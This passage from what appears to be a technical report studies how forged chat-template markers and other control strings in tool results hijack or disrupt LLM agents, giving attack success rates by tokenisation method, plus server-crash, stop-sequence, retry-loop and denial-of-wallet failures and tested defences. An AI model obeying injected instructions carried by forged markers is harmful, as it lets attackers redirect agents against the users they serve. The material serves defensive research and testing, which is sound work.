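None of the 16,415 altered markers produced a reserved number with this method, compared with 5.1% with the Hugging Face option. On prompts without an attack, the method produced the same tokens as the normal tokeniser. The models' accuracy was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it. Since the tokens were identical, the researchers attribute the difference to gpt-oss-20b, whose answers varied slightly from run to run.

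The method needs no new training, but forged system messages succeeded more often with it (68.0%) than with no defence (46.9%), as the table of treatments shows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Real markers end the user's message and open a new system message, but the same markers as ordinary text leave the planted instruction inside the user's message, where the model normally receives requests.

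The guarantee also requires that the ordinary vocabulary can't produce the reserved numbers, because emptying the table of added tokens leaves that vocabulary unchanged. Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary. For such models, they wrote an encoder that finds the shortest way to split a text without using a reserved number. At least one such split always exists because the vocabulary contains every individual byte.

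They also warn developers against bypassing the search for markers by calling the innermost part of the tokeniser directly. This skips other steps as well, so it drops spaces at the start of a text, loses some accents and returns nothing for an emoji. A typical test with plain English control strings would miss these errors.

Their own encoder is similar to nameless tokenization and did not measurably reduce performance in normal use. On 57 agent tasks with no attack, agents completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 14 percentage points.

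### How much power comes from the reserved number?

In their InjecAgent experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave models prompts with identical bytes and changed only the encoding of the forged markers. This separated the effect of a marker's reserved token ID from the effect of its text.

Encoding the markers as ordinary text also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might confuse the model. The researchers therefore added a control that kept the reserved numbers but matched that length exactly by splitting some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces than usual. The table shows how often the agent called a harmful tool in 400 cases per model.

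| Model | Reserved numbers | Reserved numbers, extra tokens elsewhere | Markers as ordinary text | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, so the large drops on the last three models come from losing the reserved numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, markers in ordinary text worked worse than no markers.

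Deng and colleagues had earlier compared the two encodings on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. They measured the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool, which fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result, but they argue that the measure was too saturated to show an effect. When they split the markers in the same way and counted successful attacks, the success rate dropped by 54 percentage points.

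The researchers think that models learn to rely on reserved tokens during chat training, where these tokens appear only at real message boundaries. All three models they compared before and after this training relied more on the reserved markers afterwards, which supports the idea. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, they changed only the list of numbers that represents each marker inside the model. The attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time when they substituted the numbers for a different reserved token, but 58.4% of the time when they used the average for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

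The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete whole tasks with several tool calls. The reserved numbers added 10.3 percentage points to the attack's success on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. They also added 9 to 20 points on the four models tested with the tool markers that the Hugging Face option misses. Ordinary tokens that resemble reserved ones can weaken any of these filters.

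### Does this help against denial of service?

Both research groups studied forged messages and hijacked agents, but neither counted crashes, errors or empty answers. Applying their results to denial of service therefore requires some inference.

The placeholder crashes are the clearest case for cleaning the input. vLLM's faulty function counted reserved numbers, so it would have ignored a placeholder encoded as ordinary text. Any of the four treatments should stop such a crash if it covers the placeholder. At the end of their Black Hat Europe talk, Ding and Xu also recommended sanitising special tokens.

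The copying test by Yang and colleagues comes closest to directly measuring whether cleaning the input prevents denial of service. Encoding raised the share of exact copies from 6.8% to 74.0%. If their explanation is right, most of the failures without encoding were answers that ended too early, which is a denial of service even though no attacker was involved. The failures that remained with encoding could be ordinary copying mistakes, but the researchers don't break them down by cause.

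Input cleaning can't stop a token that the model assembles itself, as GPT-4 did in Carlini's case. Encoding markers as ordinary text doesn't protect against stop sequences, because the server matches them by text rather than by token ID. It may even make the problem slightly worse, since a model that can copy markers accurately will write more of them. Deleting a stop sequence from the input would prevent the model from quoting it, but the model could still produce it on its own. How the tokeniser splits a marker doesn't affect a safeguard that reacts to the meaning of the text.

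It is also unclear how much cleaning helps an agent finish the user's task. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, placed instructions in tool results and measured how often agents still completed the task. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of tasks when the instructions were in plain text and 35.0% when they had forged markers, which suggests that removing the markers would help. But gpt-oss-120b fell from 66.7% without an attack to below 20% with either kind of instruction, because it made extra tool calls and stopped too soon.

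In banking tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues reduced successful hijackings from 22.5% to 6.7% by encoding the markers as ordinary text. The agent completed the user's own task in 26.6% of cases before the change and 24.0% after.

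## What limits the damage when a string gets through?

When a control string gets past the input filter, or the model writes the string itself, the rest of the software determines whether it disrupts one answer, one task or a service that hundreds of people share.

### Keeping a crash to one request

A server can avoid a placeholder crash like vLLM's by comparing a request's placeholders with its attachments before adding it to a batch. If they don't match, the server can reject that request and keep processing the others.

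The error code can affect whether an agent's harness retries a failed request. Code 400 shows that a retry is pointless. The vLLM crash returned code 500, so a harness that retries after server faults will send the placeholder again.

A server that checks only part of an input can still crash. vLLM also accepts pictures that the sender has already converted into arrays of numbers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*, the server checked how many dimensions such an array had but not its size in each dimension, and an array of the wrong size crashed the engine. The suggested workarounds were to give API keys only to trusted users or to ban media. Restricting keys wouldn't help against a placeholder on a web page, because a trusted user's agent would send the page with a valid key.

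Restricting each customer to a few workers limits the damage from crashes that nobody has foreseen. Suppose a service has eight workers and assigns each customer to one of the 28 possible pairs. If one customer's agent keeps crashing both of its workers, only customers with the same pair lose the service. Customers who share one worker with it (12 of the 28 pairs) lose half their capacity, and those on the other 15 pairs lose nothing. If every customer could use every worker, the same agent could take down all eight. However, restricting customers this way is less efficient because it splits the requests into smaller batches.

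The queue also needs a rule for requests that a worker was handling when it crashed. For example, it could stop retrying a request after two crashes. Most harmless requests from the first batch would finish on their second attempt, since they would reach the limit only if they shared a batch with the harmful one again.

### Forbidding tokens during generation

At each step, the model gives every token i a score zᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

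P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A server can stop the model from producing a token by setting the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. vLLM's *Sampling Parameters* lists one setting that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens and another that restricts output to an allowed set of tokens.

The server can ban tokens that the model has no need to generate, such as image placeholders in a model that writes only text, the marker that opens a user's turn, and reserved tokens with no use. It can't ban the end token, the token that ends a tool call, or the reasoning delimiter, because normal answers need them. If the banned tokens have a combined probability b at some step, every other token becomes 1/(1 − b) times as likely. With b = 0.1%, that is a relative increase of only about 0.1%.

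The model may still spell out a banned marker in ordinary characters. When the harness adds that answer to the history, the tokeniser can turn the spelling into the real token on the next call. A harness that encodes markers in tool results as ordinary text should therefore do the same with the model's earlier answers.

Developers can reduce stop-sequence collisions by using random strings or structured tool calls. On a server they control, they can also stop generation on a token ID, which ordinary text in the output can't match. According to vLLM's newer *sampling params* documentation, another setting makes the model continue past its end token. Anyone who can turn it on gets a very long answer without any attack text, so a shared server should remove it from customers' requests.

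### What to do when an answer ends

The harness should handle every way an answer can end. The table follows the advice in Anthropic's documentation where there is any, but the retry limits are engineering judgement.

| What comes back | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| A tool call | Check that the arguments are complete, then run the tool |
| An answer that reached the output cap | Never run an incomplete tool call; try once more with a higher cap |
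| A stop sequence matched | Accept the answer only if a stop makes sense at this point |
| A refusal | Discard any partial answer; remove the text that caused it or try another model |
| A full context window | Treat the answer as truncated and shorten the history |
| A pause in a long series of server-side tool calls | Send the response back unchanged, a limited number of times |
| A natural ending with no content | Treat it as a failure |
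| An unknown value, or none | Stop and report the problem |

Anthropic's longer example for handling finish reasons has separate branches for five values and returns the text for everything else. An empty answer, an answer cut short by a stop sequence and any value Anthropic adds later would all pass as finished. A safer program stops on any value it wasn't written to handle, and when a streamed answer breaks off before the finish reason arrives.

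An empty answer can occur without an attack. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and a normal finish reason, particularly after a tool result. One cause is a harness that adds text after each tool result. Claude picks up the pattern that a user speaks next, so it ends its turn. Another cause is sending Claude's finished answer back without adding anything. Anthropic advises developers to correct the message structure first and, if that fails, to add a new user message asking Claude to continue. Repeating the request unchanged doesn't help.

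The finish reason also can't show whether an answer is good. tianpan.co's *Your stop_reason Is Lying* describes an agent that wrote half a file because its tool call had reached the output cap. The agent treated the file as complete, and other agents built on it for 20 hours. The post doesn't give enough detail to verify the case, but it suggests simple remedies, such as validating the arguments of every tool call, checking whether the last 32 characters look like an ending, and flagging answers that are shorter than 95% of earlier ones.

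These checks can miss an answer cut off by a stop sequence at a heading, because it usually ends with a complete paragraph and looks finished. The length rule also flags about 5% of normal answers by design, so a task with 50 calls has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. A flag can justify a closer look but shouldn't stop the agent.

### A file edit that never finished

In the 2026 forum thread *ACP edit file hangs*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reported that its editing tool took about four seconds on a 30-kilobyte file but hung on a 35-kilobyte one. The user's test script timed out after 60 seconds in one run and 240 in another.

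The user suspected that a second model, which carries out the edits, had reached its output cap. If the software recognised only a natural ending as the end of an answer, it would keep waiting for more text after the cap had cut the answer off. Later evidence weakened this hypothesis. Cursor's staff edited a 50-kilobyte file without trouble, though on a Mac, while the user was on Linux. The user then found that the fault occurred only when another program controlled the agent through a protocol called ACP. The staff concluded that the editing method wasn't the cause and passed the bug to their developers.

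A time limit on the tool would have turned the endless wait into an error that the agent could handle, whatever the cause. Time limits are therefore useful even against strings that nobody has thought of.

### Removing the text that caused the failure

A retry can fix a chance failure, but a string that always causes a failure stays in the history and breaks every later call. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused a refusal, or to clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Another Claude model will usually answer a refused request, according to Anthropic, but the first model may refuse again if the harness returns to it with the same history. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal is not billed if it arrives before any output, so a loop of refusals may not trigger a spending limit.

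The harness first has to find the bad text. If the previous call worked and this one fails on every retry, the cause is probably the newest text. If the harness added eight tool results at once and one of them is causing the failure, it can find that one in three calls by halving the set of possible causes each time. Intermittent failures are harder to trace, because the string may have been in the prompt for several calls before it caused one.

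The harness should replace the tool result's content with a short note that the text is missing, without quoting the string. Deleting the whole result causes a new error, because Anthropic's API rejects a tool call that has no result. The note should go inside the tool result, because text after the result can lead to empty answers. The harness should also keep the agent from opening the same page again.

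An attacker could add one of these strings to a malicious file so that the harness removes the file from a security review. The final report therefore has to name everything the harness removed, and a review with a missing file shouldn't count as complete.

### One poisoned page in two loops

Suppose an agent has to read ten web pages. Its first prompt has 5,000 tokens, each page adds 2,000, and a normal answer has 200. (This ignores the small amount the answers add to later prompts.) Without an attack, the agent needs 11 calls, ten to request the pages and one to write the result.

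Suppose the fourth page keeps the model from ending its answer, so every call that includes the page runs to a cap of 16,000 output tokens. A loop without checks may accept the truncated text as final, or it may retry without limit. At 50 tokens per second, each attempt takes about 320 seconds, so the loop would make about 90 attempts in an eight-hour night. A loop with checks retries once, replaces the page with a note and moves on.

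| Loop | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11 | 165,000 | 2,200 | All ten pages |
| Accepts any ending | 5 | 45,000 | 16,800 | Truncated text that counts as finished |
| Retries all night | 94 | 1,202,000 | 1,440,800 | Nothing |
| Retries once, then removes the page | 13 | 177,000 | 34,200 | Nine pages and a note about the tenth |

The second row uses the fewest tokens but is arguably the worst, because nobody knows that the task failed. In the last row, the two failed answers account for almost all the extra tokens. A cap of 4,000 tokens would be ample for a step that only requests the next page, and would reduce the output to 10,200 tokens.

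### Budget overruns in real agents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases in which agents ran up unintended costs. Khan searched the public bug reports of 21 agent projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. The other 47 reports he kept are mostly requests for a spending limit or admissions by developers that one is missing. One user reported a loss of about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a fault in how it compressed its history.

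Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause, and retry loops were the largest group, with 27. A second person sorted them independently, and the two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the size of each group is uncertain. They agreed much more closely (0.837) on labels such as "unfixed bug" and "feature request".

None of the groups involves special strings, and a search for reports of overruns can't show how common overruns are. The remedies still apply to special strings, because a retry loop costs the same whether a bad string or a broken tool started it.

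Khan also compared ways to enforce a spending cap of $0.02 on a retry loop. Five existing tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs each. Some of them limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit the cost of a step, and others checked the cost only after each call. Khan's own program never exceeded the cap, because it makes a call only if

spent so far + estimated input cost + cost of the longest allowed answer ≤ budget

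The program is written in Rust, whose compiler can prevent two parts of a program from spending the same money. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimate worked just as well. The compiler helps when several agents share a budget, because two of them can read the same balance before either records its spending. An unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs, while three correctly written versions never did.

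In the ten-page example, suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the budget is twice the normal cost of the task. The check would stop the all-night loop after three failed calls instead of 90. But it would also stop the careful loop at its tenth call, because the check reserves money for 16,000 output tokens on each call. With a cap of 4,000 output tokens per call, the careful loop finishes well within the budget.

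Khan's default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost. He excludes reasoning models from his guarantee because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the output cap doesn't cover. For those models, developers also need the provider's own limit on reasoning.

### Attacks on the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for useless computation. It becomes denial of service when the budget for a task runs out before the task is done. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six model families, most of them with a malicious tool that returned padding and encouraged another call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless session. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times as long as the first prompt. That ratio makes the attack look worse than the bill does, partly because the first prompts were only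 2 to 10 tokens long.

Before each call, the researchers' defence checks the prompt's size, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. They replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed limits, and the defence stopped every attack under all three. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed traces that stay below the growth limit. The other limits stopped those at a cost of no more than $0.105. In live tests, the defence stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

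The moderate growth limit gave only two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. The moderate limit of five consecutive tool steps interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, causing the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. When the step limit applied only if the prompt was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of the 60.

They then compared two spending rules on 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4. The agent completed 13 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10, and 22 when it could earn up to $0.16 by reaching milestones that the harness verified. They didn't test a fixed budget of $0.16, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the milestones rather than the extra money. The milestone rule also works only when software can check a task's intermediate results.

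These attacks use plausible text and need no special string. The limits would contain an endless answer or a retry loop, but not a refusal, a crash or an empty answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found signs of such limits in only 71 of 3,830 public code repositories for tool servers and their connections. This is weak evidence about agents, because the researchers argue that the limits belong in the harness.

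### Should a failed check stop the agent?

When a safety check fails, stopping the agent keeps it safe but makes the service unavailable, while continuing without the check keeps the service running but removes the protection. The harness can instead block only risky actions, as in the web-shop example, and it can often continue without the suspicious document.

The best way to handle a failure depends on who is harmed when the agent stops. If a stranger's contribution to a software project makes the review fail, refusing to merge it mainly delays the stranger. In a customer-service queue, one person's message could hold up everyone else, so setting that message aside makes more sense. The hardest case is an agent that watches for intruders, because an attacker gains whether it stops or skips the suspicious log entry. The failure itself therefore has to raise an alarm.

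Passing doubtful cases to a person works only when there are few of them. At two minutes each, 200 documents take almost seven hours to review, and an attacker can easily produce more.

### Measured defences and a test set

The best evidence concerns costs. The case for most of the other defences rests on the known cause of the failure or on a provider's advice, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of them against control strings.

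| Defence | Failure that it contains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing placeholders with attachments | Server crash | The known cause of vLLM's crash |
| Separating workers | Crash that spreads to other users | Engineering judgement |
| Forbidding unneeded special tokens | Early ending or change of subject | Engineering judgement |
| Random stop sequences or structured tool calls | Answer that breaks off | Engineering judgement |
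| Capping output | Endless answer | Measured for cost, but doesn't rescue the task |
| Checking finish reasons and empty answers | Unfinished task that counts as finished | Provider's advice |
| Replacing the bad tool result | Repeated errors or refusals | Provider's advice, for refusals only |
| Checking the budget before each call | Retry loop | Measured by Khan |
| Limiting prompt growth | Padded tool results | Measured by Zhang, Xia and colleagues |

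Developers can test much of this themselves. A useful set would include:

| Test | Result to aim for |
|---|---|
| A file full of the model's own markers, which the agent must copy | An exact copy |
| A placeholder in a message without attachments, sent alongside 20 ordinary requests | No crash, and 20 normal answers |
| One document with the stop sequence and one with a similar harmless string | Two complete summaries |
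| Simulated API responses with every finish reason, an empty answer and half a tool call | Only complete answers count as finished |
| A simulated model that always writes up to the cap | A stop within the retry limit and the budget |
| 100 documents, of which the tenth always fails | 99 results and a report that names the tenth |
| A bad string in a saved memory file | A new session that starts without the file and reports it |

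The tests with simulated responses don't need a model, so developers can run them after every change to the harness. The placeholder test should run on an isolated server, never on a shared commercial one. The test program should also assemble the strings at runtime, because a coding agent may fail when it opens a file that contains them.

Tests with a real model need many repetitions. If a string causes no failure in 300 independent runs, the failure rate is probably below 1%, which isn't low enough for a long task. To keep the chance of any failure in 50 calls below 5%, the rate has to be about 0.1% per call, and showing that takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure.
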